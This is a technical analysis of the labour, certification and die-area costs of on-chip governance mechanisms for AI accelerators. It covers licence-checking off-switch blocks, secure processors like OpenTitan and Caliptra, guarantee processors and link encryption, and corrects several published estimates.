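Certification is separate from design and verification. FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, has seven levels of assurance. In both, a laboratory tests the product and an official body issues the certificate. The Caliptra roadmap describes version 1.0 as capable of meeting FIPS Level 1, the lowest, which requires no special protection against tampering. A governance block that has to resist tampering by its owner would need much more protection. The chipmaker also has to certify the finished module, because a certificate for an open design doesn't automatically cover every chip that contains it.

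OpenTitan's laboratory tests took place at a site certified for work at the highest Common Criteria level, but the site's certification doesn't extend to the chip. Samsung engineers were due to report in October 2026 on continuing work to make one of Caliptra's newer features, which manages keys for storage devices, comply with FIPS. Neither project's published account gives a laboratory fee or a total certification time. The development estimates therefore need a separate allowance for certification, but the amount can't be determined from these accounts.

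### Fitting a finished block into an accelerator

A design such as Caliptra comes as code, with several parts missing. In CHIPS Alliance's diagrams, the chipmaker supplies the memories, the fuses that store permanent values, and a source of electrical noise for random numbers. The chipmaker also has to connect the block to the main chip and decide which circuits may send it which commands. Caliptra's firmware accepts over 100 commands, and an earlier version failed to check the sender's privileges for some of them. According to MacDonald and colleagues, this could shut down the service or allow unauthorised access to memory. Verification engineers have to check for this kind of mistake again whenever a new chip has different connections.

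Firmware adds to this work. In the version that Kisliakov and colleagues reviewed, another component of the chip loaded Caliptra's firmware. Caliptra checked the signature on the firmware it received, but it couldn't independently measure that component's own firmware, so a designer had to trust the component too. This is a more serious problem for governance than for ordinary data-center security, because the owner may control the rest of the chip.

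Timing problems can appear even when the added circuit is correct. Park and colleagues built their design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. It filled 98.5% of the available logic slices, and the slowest signal had only 49 trillionths of a second to spare. On a chip this full, they found, adding even an unused connection could upset the timing of unrelated circuits. In another case, a shared hashing circuit responded one clock cycle later than expected. Tests of the individual blocks missed the error, which appeared only on hardware. An accelerator designer has better tools and more control over the layout, but must also fit new wiring among circuits already working close to their limits.

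Factories find defective chips quickly by linking each chip's storage elements into a long chain, setting their values and reading them back. An attacker can use the same chain to read secret keys. In experiments on other chips, HEP researchers located these storage elements optically and extracted their contents even with the test mode disabled. The designer therefore has to restrict the test circuits while keeping it possible to diagnose a failed accelerator.

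The factory or packaging plant must then give each chip its own secret, record the matching public identity and prevent anyone from copying the secret during the process. In October 2025, the chip company Rivos announced that it had done this securely for a chip using Darjeeling, the version of OpenTitan intended for integration into larger chips. That was 28 months after the code freeze for the stand-alone OpenTitan chip. Part of that time was spent developing Darjeeling itself, so the interval doesn't measure integration time. But it suggests that a company reusing a completed design can still have years of work left.

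Starting security work late also adds cost. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Why It's So Difficult — And Costly — To Secure Chips*, George Wall of the design-software company Cadence said that security considerations for always-on processors are "difficult to shoehorn in later". Design teams also have to check how last-minute changes to other circuits affect security. An accelerator maker could therefore spend less by including a governance block in its next design from the start than by adding one to a nearly finished design.

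None of these projects reports integration labour separately, so there is no figure to add to Petrie and Aarne's 10–40 person-years.

### The price of another manufacturing round

The public figures for a corrected mask set are for chips far less advanced than a modern accelerator. A reader commenting on the Bunnie Studios post puts a full set for an old 180-nanometre process at less than $90,000. At 22 nanometres, the post treats Cramium's whole $20 million as the potential cost of a fatal fault in the processor core. That figure includes design work and other expenses as well as masks. Leading accelerators use much finer processes, which need more masks and more precise ones, and foundries don't publish what they charge for them.

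OpenTitan's developers had validated chips three months after tape-out. A second round of manufacturing to fix a fault would take roughly another three months, plus the time to diagnose the fault, change the layout and repeat the tests. An accelerator would probably take longer, since a finer process has more manufacturing steps. If the designer can fix the fault by changing only the wiring, the foundry can use wafers it set aside before the wiring stage, which saves time and requires fewer new masks.

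The governance block should be charged the cost of another round multiplied by the increase in the chance of needing one. If a round cost $20 million and the block raised that chance by 10 percentage points (both figures are invented), the expected cost would be $2 million. But if the block alone causes the failure, the company pays the full $20 million, which would buy about 67 person-years at the assumed rate. Given the low first-time success rate in Siemens' survey, most accelerator projects should expect another round with or without the block. Engineers could correct a fault in the block in that round at little extra cost, provided they found it in time.

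### Does 10–40 person-years fit the record?

The range fits a prototype. HEP's fifteen authors and Cramium's budget are compatible with it, and HEP's team got working chips within 18 months. The range also seems reasonable for adapting a finished design to check licences. Nvidia helped to found Caliptra, so it would be starting with a familiar block. Much of the remaining work would be in the counter, the licence firmware and the connection that stops unlicensed computation.

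The range looks too low for a new guarantee processor that is ready for mass production. The commit-based estimate for OpenTitan is 150 to 290 person-years, or about $45 million to $87 million in labour. That estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because engineers differ in how often they commit changes. OpenTitan's developers were working out how to run an open hardware project, and they made a complete chip with documentation for outside users. A company repeating the work could avoid some of that effort. But OpenTitan doesn't do the accelerator checks or fast link encryption that Petrie and Aarne want.

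The time estimates have the same problem. CNAS's lower estimate of 18 months is close to the time HEP took to reach a prototype, but Caliptra took about four years to reach products and OpenTitan took more than seven. Petrie and Aarne estimate two to four years before deployment, which would require a team to be at least as fast as Caliptra, whose founders include two of the largest accelerator designers.

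### What AI tools have changed

Park and colleagues report that one developer used Anthropic's Claude Code to build a complicated security circuit, covering two post-quantum cryptographic schemes, in five to six months. That is about half a person-year for the developer, though the paper has five authors. The developer set the tasks, reviewed every output and made the physical hardware decisions. The circuit generated keys and stored them in encrypted form, and it passed 779,945 checks without a failure.

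The AI did best on work that it could check by reading files or running software. It succeeded at 71.6% of 232 recorded tasks, including 85% of documentation tasks and 70% of verification tasks. Its success rate fell to 53% for converting the design into a working layout and 50% for connecting it to real hardware. About half the tasks with records of editing needed human corrections. The project also avoided some of the hardest work, since it used an FPGA, which doesn't need new masks, and the designers didn't claim that the circuit resisted side-channel attacks. Without a similar project done by hand, we can't tell how much labour they saved.

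AI has also become useful for finding security bugs. MacDonald and colleagues gave AI agents each project's security rules, had other agents challenge the findings, and asked for a working test of each finding that survived. Maintainers of Caliptra, OpenTitan and a related firmware project confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs. Some of the 37 findings in one part of Caliptra may be duplicates, because separate runs could find the same bug. Three projects have used the system on more than 800 proposed code changes in four months.

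The AI system still misses many bugs. Of 34 known Caliptra bugs, it found 10 with one Google model and 17 with another. With the first model, its searching agents had found 18 of the bugs, but its reviewing agents dismissed 8 of them. Human maintainers who judged the same finding agreed only 51% of the time, mainly because they differed over whether a missing defence counted as a bug. AI can produce candidate bugs quickly, but engineers still have to decide what the security rules require.

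Estimates from 2024 and 2025 probably overstate the labour for writing, testing and documenting a block, at least for a company that uses current AI tools well. As a rough illustration, assume that this labour is 60% of the total and that AI halves it. The total then falls by 30%, which reduces Petrie and Aarne's estimate from 10–40 person-years to 7–28, and the OpenTitan estimate to roughly 105–200. The saving could be larger with newer models, since AI has improved quickly at this work, or smaller if companies spend the time they save on more thorough checks. They have good reason to do so, because attackers can run the same bug-finding tools on an open design.

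AI should reduce the labour more than it shortens the schedule. It may bring the code freeze forward by months, but OpenTitan's team took another 33 months after the freeze to get its chip into Chromebooks, and much of the work in that period depends on factories, laboratories and the release dates of other companies' products.

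## How much die area would thousands of licence-checking blocks take?

Estimates of die area are firmer than estimates of labour because anyone can measure a finished circuit. The most explicit estimate, in Petrie's off-switch paper of September 2025, is that 10,000 security blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The estimate is graded "derived". Ansari reports it as less than 1% without redoing the calculation. If each block had a circuit large enough to check modern signatures, the blocks would take up about 1%, and post-quantum versions could take up several percent.

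### What one block does

A security block is a dead man's switch. Valid licences give it an allowance, and when that runs out, the block stops the essential chip function it controls. Petrie chose this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. Each licence is valid for only one random number, which the block generates with a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose output flips at slightly irregular intervals. Petrie cites an oscillator design with only 70 transistors, and puts the chance that a new number matches any earlier licence at about 1 in 10²⁵, even after trillions of licences. A small controller elsewhere on the chip collects the numbers from all the blocks and sends them to the licence issuer. The controller needs little protection because the design treats everything outside a block as untrusted.

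The essential function can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends a data packet left or right according to the first bit of its address. If the switch stops working, the chip produces wrong results, so an attacker has to defeat the block without damaging the switch. Petrie would make this harder by putting the block's transistors next to the switch's.

Ansari objects that the blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie relies on their number and small size for protection. On processes below 7 nanometres, the circuit features are too fine for most common ion-beam editing tools to resolve, and an attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits on every chip. A single secure processor is easier to enclose, but an attacker would only have to defeat that one processor.

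### From gates to square millimetres

Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors per block. A signature circuit of about 9,000 gates uses 36,000 of them, and rounding up leaves 4,000 for the random number generator, the allowance and the essential function. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

The H100's die measures 814 mm², so it averages 98 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, the 10,000 blocks would cover 4.1 mm². Each would be about 20 micrometres (µm) on a side, and spreading them evenly would put one every 285 µm.

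Nvidia's newer B200 has 208 billion transistors on two dies, which together measure roughly 1,600 mm². The same 10,000 blocks would use 0.19% of its transistors and about 3 mm². But a bigger chip also has more data paths to guard. Keeping the same spacing between blocks would take about 20,000 of them, or 0.4% of the transistors.

Petrie doesn't derive the figure of 10,000 blocks per chip. Elsewhere in the same paper, he assumes 1,000 when estimating how many licences the issuer would have to sign, which would make every area figure here a tenth as large. The number of blocks a chip needs depends on how many an attacker could disable, and nobody has tested how many that is on a real accelerator.

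The blocks' share of the H100's transistors differs slightly from their share of its area, because memory packs more transistors into a square millimetre than logic does. The chip's main caches and registers hold about 116 megabytes, which at six transistors per bit is around 6 billion transistors, or 7% of the total. If memory is twice as dense as everything else, the rest of the chip averages about 95 million transistors per square millimetre, and the blocks need 4.2 mm² instead of 4.1. However, the circuits that connect the chip to its external memory and to other chips take up a lot of space for few transistors, so ordinary logic is probably denser than this average, and the blocks would need less area.

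### The 9,000-gate circuit leaves out most of the signature check

The choice of starting circuit matters more. *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011) describes a processor of 8,958 gates for low-power devices, made on a 130-nanometre process. The paper's figures are for point multiplication, the central operation of elliptic-curve cryptography. One multiplication takes 285,000 clock cycles and in effect adds a point on a curve to itself an enormous number of times, using shortcuts. Working backwards from the result to the number of additions is infeasible, which makes the signature hard to forge.

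Petrie calls this a compact circuit for ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature algorithm, but point multiplication is only one part of ECDSA. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers. To check it, a circuit has to hash the message, invert one of the numbers, do two point multiplications, add the results and compare the answer with the other number. Wenger, Feldhofer and Felber (2010), in *Low-Resource Hardware Design of an Elliptic Curve Processor for Contactless Devices*, found that point multiplication takes about 95% of the running time. The remaining steps take little time but need more program code and memory.

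Wenger and Hutter (2011) give the size of the complete circuit in a companion paper, *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations*, which extends their processor to make and check full signatures. Point multiplication alone needed 9,301 gates on one kind of curve, close to the 9,000 that Petrie used. Checking a signature needed 15,747 or 16,618 gates, depending on the kind of curve, so the corrected count is 75–85% higher than Petrie's.

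The 15,747-gate total includes memory: the processor takes 4,066 gates, the stored program 7,589 and the working memory 4,088. The 8,958-gate figure almost certainly includes memory too, since Wenger and Hutter give it as the processor's total size and a similar processor without memory needs under 4,000 gates.

The split also limits how far a designer could shrink the block. A licence arrives only about twice a day, so a smaller, slower processor would be fast enough, but it would save little because memory makes up three quarters of the area. Several blocks could share one copy of the program, which would save almost half the area of each additional block. However, an attacker who changed the shared copy would defeat all of those blocks at once, and the reason for having thousands of blocks is that each one is independent.

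The curves in these circuits are also too small for a new product. A 163-bit curve offers roughly 80 bits of security and a 192-bit curve roughly 96, while new designs commonly use 256-bit curves for about 128 bits. Moving Wenger and Hutter's 192-bit circuit to 256 bits makes the working memory a third larger. The program could grow by up to 78%, because its multiplication routine writes out every step instead of using a loop. With both changes, the circuit would take 17,000 to 23,000 gates. Adding an assumed 2,000 gates for the random number, the allowance and the essential function brings the block to 19,000 to 25,000 gates.

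| Version of the block | Gates per block | Transistors per block | 10,000 blocks, share of an H100's transistors | Area on an H100 | Share of a B200's transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's estimate | 9,000 | 40,000 | 0.5% | 4.1 mm² | 0.19% |
| Full signature check, 191- or 192-bit curve | 15,747–16,618 | 63,000–66,000 | 0.8% | 6.4–6.8 mm² | 0.3% |
| Full check, 256-bit curve, with the other parts | 19,000–25,000 | 76,000–100,000 | 1.0–1.3% | 7.7–10.2 mm² | 0.4–0.5% |

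The gate counts don't transfer exactly between manufacturing processes. Wenger and colleagues' signing processor took 11,686 gates at 180 nanometres, and a nearly identical design took 14,644 at 130 nanometres. Wenger and Hutter attribute this 25% difference to the different process and design software. Those two processes are neighbouring generations, and an H100 is many generations further on. Memory has also shrunk more slowly than logic in recent processes, so a block that is mostly memory would shrink less than one that is mostly logic.

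The blocks would be fast enough. Checking a signature takes about 1.4 million cycles on the 192-bit curve and would take perhaps 3.4 million on a 256-bit one. At a modest 100 megahertz, the longer check would take 34 milliseconds. The accelerator can keep working during the check, provided the new licence arrives before the old allowance runs out.

### The AES block and its 20 µm²

Petrie also proposes blocks that don't use public-key cryptography, in case someone finds a way to break it. Each would hold a 256-bit secret key shared with the issuer and check licences with AES, the standard encryption algorithm. Because these blocks contain a secret, the AES circuit has to resist side-channel attacks.

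According to Petrie, such a circuit takes 20 µm² on a 40-nanometre process. This can't be right, because that area has room for fewer than 30 gates, too few even to store the 128 bits that AES works on. A compact AES accelerator made at 40 nanometres, without side-channel protection, occupies 1,800 µm², 90 times as much. Even on a finer 22-nanometre process, the encryption circuit in *340 mV-1.1 V, 289 Gbps/W, 2090-Gate NanoAES Hardware Accelerator* (Mathew, Satpathy and colleagues, 2015) takes 2,200 µm².

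For this figure, Petrie cites *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). Its abstract reports an area saving of at least 55% compared with the leading protected design, but gives no area in square micrometres. The area can instead be estimated from the gate counts of other circuits. Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues built an unprotected AES circuit with 2,400 gates, and a protected one can take about 6,000. If a 55% saving applied to that protected circuit, it would need about 2,700 gates. At 40 nanometres, 2,700 to 6,000 gates would occupy roughly 2,000 to 4,500 µm², or 100 to 225 times Petrie's figure.

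Petrie's claim that tens of thousands of these AES circuits would fit still holds after the correction. At four transistors per gate, 10,000 of them would use 108 to 240 million transistors, or 0.14–0.3% of an H100's total, and even 30,000 would use less than 1%. The 20 µm² figure is too low, but the error matters little because the circuit is small either way.

This sum leaves out some of the parts around the AES core. The gate counts are for AES with 128-bit keys, and a 256-bit version needs more storage. The keys would sit in antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage permanently alters, and the high-voltage circuit also needs space. Protected AES circuits also use 18 random bits for each substitution step, or about 5,000 for one encryption with a 256-bit key. Moradi and colleagues found that their protected version was still vulnerable to some sophisticated attacks.

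Petrie sketches two more variants that depend on antifuses. One replaces the random number with a block's identity and a licence counter, and uses up an antifuse for each licence. Daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 antifuses per block. In the other, which uses no cryptography, each block stores 10,000 secret bits, and a monthly licence has to reveal the 50 that the block requests. At an assumed two transistors per bit, 10,000 of these blocks would need 200 million transistors for the secrets, or 0.25% of an H100's transistors. Their share of the die area would be larger, because antifuses need thicker insulation than ordinary transistors and don't shrink as well.

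### What the transistor count omits

Petrie acknowledges that the blocks, although small, "could complicate the physical design phase", when engineers place the circuits and wire them together. The average density of an H100 already allows for ordinary wiring and gaps, but thousands of small, scattered blocks will probably pack less densely than large, regular structures. If they pack half as densely as the average, the 256-bit version takes 15–20 mm² on an H100, or 1.9–2.5% of the die.

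The blocks also need a network to carry random numbers out and licences back. The amount of data is small, at 160 kilobytes for 10,000 random numbers and 640 kilobytes for 10,000 elliptic-curve signatures. (Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes for the random numbers fits 1,000 blocks.) A designer could link the blocks in chains, with each block passing data to the next. At 285 µm apart, 10,000 blocks would need nearly 3 metres of links. These could run slowly and use few wires, but they would cross areas where wiring space is already scarce. A break in a chain would cut off every block beyond it, so the network needs alternative routes.

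The delay the blocks add could be a bigger problem than their area. In each clock cycle, signals have to get through a section of circuitry before the next cycle starts, and the time left over is called slack. A switch controlled by a security block adds a small delay. Petrie sensibly suggests putting the blocks where there is plenty of slack, but the security argument also depends on having several blocks on every computing and data path, including the busiest ones. If the added delay forced the designer to run the chip 1% slower, the loss would be twice the 0.5% Petrie estimates for area.

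Total energy use is negligible. On Wenger and Hutter's 130-nanometre process, one signature check uses 57 microjoules, so twenty thousand checks a day would use just over 1 joule, about as much as a B200 consumes in a millisecond. But the checks shouldn't all run at full speed together, because 10,000 circuits running at 1 gigahertz on that process would draw about 400 watts. At 10 megahertz, they would draw 4 watts and finish in about 0.14 seconds. A modern process needs much less power at either speed. Idle transistors also leak a little current, so a designer might want to switch off the signature circuits between licences, which takes some extra control circuitry.

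An off-switch complicates factory testing. The allowance starts at zero, so a new chip can't run the functions its blocks control, and the factory can't test them. The factory could have its own signing machine, but this would have to be guarded as carefully as the issuer's own keys. Alternatively, the chip could have a test mode that bypasses the blocks, but an attacker would try to reactivate it. Engineers also need to test the inside of each block without giving the chip's owner a way to change the allowance. The circuits for this take up die area, though probably less than the blocks themselves.

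Using thousands of blocks helps against attackers but makes accidental failures more likely. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each block had a one-in-a-million chance per day of wrongly stopping its part of the chip. With 10,000 blocks per chip, about 1% of accelerators would have a false stop every day, or 100 a day in a cluster of 10,000 accelerators. Petrie argues that designers can control this risk as they do for other IP blocks. He may be right, but the methods include duplicate circuits and error correction, which add area. Manufacturing defects are easier to handle in blocks that each control one of many identical computing units than in blocks on a shared data path, which have no spares. Chipmakers already switch off defective computing units and sell the rest of the chip.

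None of these items has a published area figure for the off-switch. Together they could plausibly double the area of the blocks. The packing assumption above allows for that, but the factor of two is a guess.

### A post-quantum block

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the issuer's private key from its elliptic-curve public key and forge licences. NIST, the US standards agency, has issued standards for post-quantum signatures, which are designed to resist such attacks. A security block's algorithm and public key are fixed in silicon, so a maker can't replace them in chips it has already sold if someone finds a weakness.

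Petrie recommends using several algorithms on each chip, some resistant to quantum computers, but gives no gate count for a post-quantum block. The standards imply a minimum size. ML-DSA, the main US standard for post-quantum signatures, has signatures of 2,420 bytes at its smallest setting, compared with 64 bytes for a 256-bit elliptic curve. The block has to store nearly all of the signature, because the check reads the same parts several times and an attacker could change them between reads if they were kept outside the block. It also needs room for at least two lists of 256 numbers, at 23 bits each, and for the 1,600 bits that the hash function works on.

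These come to about 33,000 bits. At six transistors per bit, the memory alone takes about 200,000 transistors, five times as many as Petrie's entire block. Ten thousand blocks would need about 2 billion transistors for memory, or 2.5% of the transistors in an H100.

The block also needs arithmetic, hashing and control circuits. If these take 25,000 to 100,000 gates, which is a guess, the block has 300,000 to 600,000 transistors in total. Ten thousand blocks would take 3.8–7.5% of an H100's transistors and 31 to 61 mm² at its average transistor density, or 1.4–2.9% of a B200's transistors. With 1,000 blocks, the share of an H100 falls to 0.4–0.75%. The network would also have to carry more data, since each set of 10,000 licences would grow from 640 kilobytes to 24 megabytes.

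Signatures built only from hash functions might allow a smaller block. The United States has standardised one such scheme, LMS, and checking its signatures requires little more than a hash circuit and a small amount of memory. But an LMS key can sign only a limited number of messages, at most about 33 million for a single tree of hashes. Petrie's system would issue two billion licences a day for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, using up about 60 of the largest trees every day. The issuer could stack trees to sign more, but this would make the signatures longer and give each block more work. The issuer would also have to never use the same part of a key twice, even after restoring a backup.

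A mixture of designs would use fewer transistors than making every block post-quantum. One thousand ML-DSA blocks and 9,000 protected AES circuits of 6,000 gates each would use 0.65–1.0% of an H100's transistors, excluding key storage and the other omitted items. That is about as many as 10,000 elliptic-curve blocks would use, and the licences would no longer depend on elliptic curves. The designer would have to put both kinds of block on every important path. Otherwise, an attacker who extracted the AES keys could run the chip on the paths that only AES blocks guard.

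## How much die area would one secure processor, counters and link encryption take?

One secure processor, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, would occupy roughly 0.2 to 0.8 mm² of an H100, or 0.03–0.1% of the die. By comparison, 10,000 security blocks that check modern signatures would take about 1%. Encrypting the chip's fast links would take another 0.1–0.2%. The guarantee processor is much bigger, at perhaps 5 to 10 mm² on a B200. These figures are graded "derived", although several rest on assumptions about how well circuits shrink.

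### OpenTitan at an H100's density

OpenTitan's *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (2024) puts Earl Grey, the stand-alone chip, at 4.06 million gate equivalents. This figure comes from synthesis, in which software turns hardware code into a list of gates and adds up their sizes. Logic accounts for 2.19 million gate equivalents. The rest are memories, fuses and the pads that connect the chip to a circuit board, which a block inside an accelerator doesn't need. *Area Comparison of CHERIoT and PMP in Ibex* (Riedel, van der Maas and colleagues, 2025) reports the same logic total on a different manufacturing process, so the count looks reliable.

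The main processor is a small part of the design. Riedel and colleagues found that in a version with a plain core, the core took 2.8% of the logic, while circuits for encryption, hashing, random numbers and keys took 63%. Connections to other devices took 15%. OpenTitan's Darjeeling version leaves out several of these connections.

An H100 averages 24.6 million gates per square millimetre, at four transistors per gate. At that density, OpenTitan's 2.18 million gates of logic would take 0.09 mm², excluding the pads.

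Memory needs a separate calculation because it shrinks less than logic. TSMC's 3-nanometre N3E process packs logic about 1.6 times as densely as its 5-nanometre process but uses a memory cell of the same size. The H100's process belongs to the 5-nanometre family, so a memory designed for 5 nanometres is a suitable reference. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* lists memories that hold 477,440 bits in 0.0236 mm², or about 0.05 µm² per bit. At that density, OpenTitan's roughly 1.5 million bits of working memory and fixed program memory would take about 0.07 mm².

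In OpenTitan's synthesis results, fuses take about 25 times as much area per bit as the main memory, and 2 kilobytes of them take as much area as 285,000 gates. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) describes Carfield, a 16-nanometre research chip with an OpenTitan-based secure section. Carfield fits 70 million gates into 16.1 mm². At that density, the fuses take 0.07 mm², which is a cautious estimate for chips made on smaller processes because it assumes that fuses don't shrink at all below 16 nanometres.

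The total is 0.23 mm², or 0.32 mm² if the logic is only half as dense as the H100's average. Even if circuits didn't shrink at all on processes newer than 16 nanometres, OpenTitan would take 0.8 mm² at Carfield's density, or 0.1% of an H100.

This estimate leaves out the flash memory that holds OpenTitan's firmware, because the synthesis counts no area for it. OpenTitan's datasheet lists two banks of 512 kilobytes. Foundries don't offer embedded flash on processes as fine as the H100's, but the designer could use ordinary on-chip memory instead and reload it from an external chip at every startup. A megabyte of that memory would take 0.41 mm², more than the rest of the block.

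Ciani and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential*, made this substitution in a 22-nanometre layout. They cut the flash's main data area to 64 kilobytes, but the flash section still took about 35% of OpenTitan's area. OpenTitan was the largest part of their 7.28 mm² chip, and they concluded that it would need further cuts to suit very small designs. Its size is a problem for a sensor or a phone accessory, but hardly for an 814 mm² accelerator.

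### Caliptra and the meaning of "gate"

Caliptra's published gate count is harder to use because Microsoft's Bryankel, who gives 1,640,145 gates for the complete 2.1 subsystem, doesn't define a gate. Bryankel probably counted cells, the ready-made logic elements that synthesis software places, many of which are bigger than a simple gate. At four transistors per gate, the whole subsystem would take 0.07 mm² of an H100, which is too small, because the logic in just one part of it, the post-quantum accelerator Adam's Bridge, takes 0.086 mm² at 5 nanometres. Saarinen's *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks* (2025) estimates from the area of an earlier version that this accelerator alone contains about 3 million gate equivalents.

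Working from areas avoids the problem. *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection* (Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut) puts the accelerator at about 3.4 times the area of Caliptra's elliptic-curve circuit. The two circuits together have about 0.11 mm² of logic. According to Bryankel, cryptography and key handling make up 62% of the gates, so the logic of the whole subsystem takes at least 0.18 mm². Allowing for the other encryption and hashing circuits raises the estimate to about 0.25 mm².

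The memory takes up about as much area as the logic. CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification lists 512 kilobytes of instruction and data memory and 96 kilobytes of fixed program memory. At the density of Adam's Bridge's memories, these would occupy 0.25 mm², though larger memories usually fit more bits into the same area. Logic and memory together would take about 0.5 mm², or nearly 0.8 mm² if the logic is half as dense.

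*Caliptra – First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips*, an independent report by the newsletter SemiAnalysis, supports the same conclusion. It cites an unnamed engineer on the project who put the first version at well under 1 mm² on a 7-nanometre-class process. That version had no post-quantum accelerator, and slides from the 2023 Hot Chips chip-design conference show three 128-kilobyte memories and 32 kilobytes of fixed program memory.

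A governance block could be smaller than Caliptra. Caliptra's signature accelerator, Adam's Bridge, checks a signature in 18,770 clock cycles, or about 31 microseconds at 600 megahertz. A licence might arrive only twice a day, so a slower, smaller circuit could be enough. Protection against side channels makes the accelerator about six times larger, according to Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut. The block needs this protection if it signs reports of its counts, which takes a secret key, but not if it only checks licences. Saarinen notes that other protected circuits for the same signature scheme are only 10–30% as large as Adam's Bridge.

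Extending OpenTitan's existing arithmetic circuit to speed up post-quantum signatures takes less die area than adding a dedicated accelerator. Abdulrahman's extension increased the number of cells in the full design by less than 3% and made tasks run 6 to 9 times faster than on the unmodified circuit.

Chipmakers rarely publish the area of their secure processors. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each Nvidia GPU already contains 10 to 40 small processors based on the open RISC-V standard, some of which manage the chip and its security. OpenTitan's hardened core, which includes a duplicate core to catch faults, takes 187,000 gates. Forty cores of that size would use 0.04% of an H100's transistors. If Nvidia reused one of its existing processors to check licences, the extra area could be close to zero, but outsiders would find a proprietary processor harder to audit.

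### A processor that can recheck the accelerator's work

Checking a licence takes a few million operations, but checking an AI calculation requires repeating part of it. An H100's matrix circuits perform 1.98×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, or 15 trillion for each of its 132 active compute units. OpenTitan's core, at the 500 megahertz that Ciani and colleagues targeted, executes at most half a billion instructions a second, so it would need more than eight hours to repeat what one compute unit does in a second.

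Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest a guarantee processor as fast as one compute unit on a Blackwell chip. The data-center design has 160 units across its two dies, and a B200 has 148 of them switched on, so the processor would equal 1/148 of the chip's computing power, or 0.68%. Petrie and Aarne put the share at 1/192, or 0.52%, but 192 is the number of units in the full GB202, Nvidia's largest Blackwell chip for graphics cards.

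The share of the area is smaller, because much of each die holds shared memory and connections to other chips. Dividing the B200's 1,600 mm² by all 160 units gives an upper limit of 10 mm² per unit. If we assume the units fill half the silicon, each takes 5 mm². At 5–10 mm², the guarantee processor would use 0.3–0.6% of a B200 and be at least six times the size of Caliptra. An open design from a small team might need more area, since Nvidia has spent many generations making its compute units compact.

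A smaller processor with a tenth of the speed would be good enough for rules about the total size of a training run, but poor at finding a few forbidden operations. It could recheck 0.068% of everything the chip does, or 680 entries in a log of a million, compared with about 0.68% for the faster version. If 1% of the entries were false, and the processor chose its samples unpredictably, the chance of missing every false entry would be about 0.1%. If only 0.01% were false, the chance would be 93%.

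One way to guard against backdoors, Petrie and Aarne suggest, is to run the same instructions on guarantee processors from different manufacturers and compare the outputs. Two processors would take 10–20 mm². Three would take 15–30 mm² but could settle a disagreement by majority vote. To catch only outside interference, a designer could duplicate just the control circuits, because an attacker who disturbed them might cause the check to be skipped altogether. Disturbing the arithmetic would usually cause a mismatch with the accelerator's result and prompt another check.

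The processor also needs access to the data it checks. In the design that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. Holding one microsecond of traffic from an H100's fast links takes 900 kilobytes of memory, which occupies only about 0.36 mm². Any delay would affect every exchange between accelerators, but Ansari points out that nobody has published how much passing all this traffic through a guarantee processor would reduce performance.

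### Encrypting the links

Petrie and Aarne give an order-of-magnitude estimate of what encryption would take on an H100. AES with a 256-bit key scrambles the data in 14 rounds of four steps, or roughly 50 operations per byte. AES-GCM also adds a code that reveals any change to the message, which takes about half as much work again, bringing the total to about 75 operations per byte.

Encrypting traffic over NVLink, which connects nearby accelerators at 900 gigabytes a second, takes 900×10⁹ × 75, or 67.5 trillion, operations a second. Dividing by 1.98×10¹⁵ gives 3.4%. The same calculation gives 11% for traffic to the chip's main memory and 0.5% for PCIe, the connection to the host computer and the wider network. Petrie and Aarne's PCIe formula mistakenly uses the memory bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes a second, which would also give 11%, but their 0.5% is correct for the 128 gigabytes a second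 they give elsewhere.

The estimate has a more serious problem if the H100 has to do the encryption in software. The 1.98×10¹⁵ figure is for the matrix circuits, which multiply and add, but AES mostly needs table lookups and bitwise operations, which run on the integer circuits. Each compute unit can do 64 32-bit integer operations per clock cycle, which comes to about 15 trillion a second across the whole chip. Even with four bytes packed into each operation, encrypting all the NVLink traffic would use slightly more than the H100's entire integer capacity.

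Dedicated circuits need much less because their wiring is fixed for AES, so they don't have to fetch instructions or move intermediate results in and out of registers. As Petrie and Aarne explain, AES-GCM can also prepare its stream of scrambling bits before the data arrives. Encrypting the data then takes a single step, with almost no delay.

Published encryption circuits differ greatly in speed for their size. OpenTitan's AES circuit has about 110,000 gates and processes a byte every 4.5 cycles, because its designers cared more about protecting keys than about speed. Encrypting NVLink would take 8,100 copies running at 500 megahertz, or 4.5% of an H100's transistors. In 2011, Intel engineers reported a 45-nanometre circuit that encrypted 38 gigabits a second with 256-bit keys in 0.052 mm². NVLink would need 190 of these, or 9.9 mm² at 45 nanometres.

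On the 45-nanometre process that Riedel and colleagues used, a simple gate takes 0.798 µm², almost 20 times the H100's average. Scaling by that ratio shrinks the 190 circuits to 0.5 mm², though this is rough because Intel used a different process. Adding 50% for authentication brings the total to about 0.8 mm². Side-channel protection might multiply this by 2.5, the area ratio between the protected and unprotected AES circuits in the previous section.

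| Traffic on an H100 | Bandwidth | Petrie and Aarne's method | Dedicated circuits | Share of the die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3.4% of matrix operations | 0.8–1.9 mm² | 0.1–0.2% |
| Main memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% | 2.5–6.3 mm² | 0.3–0.8% |
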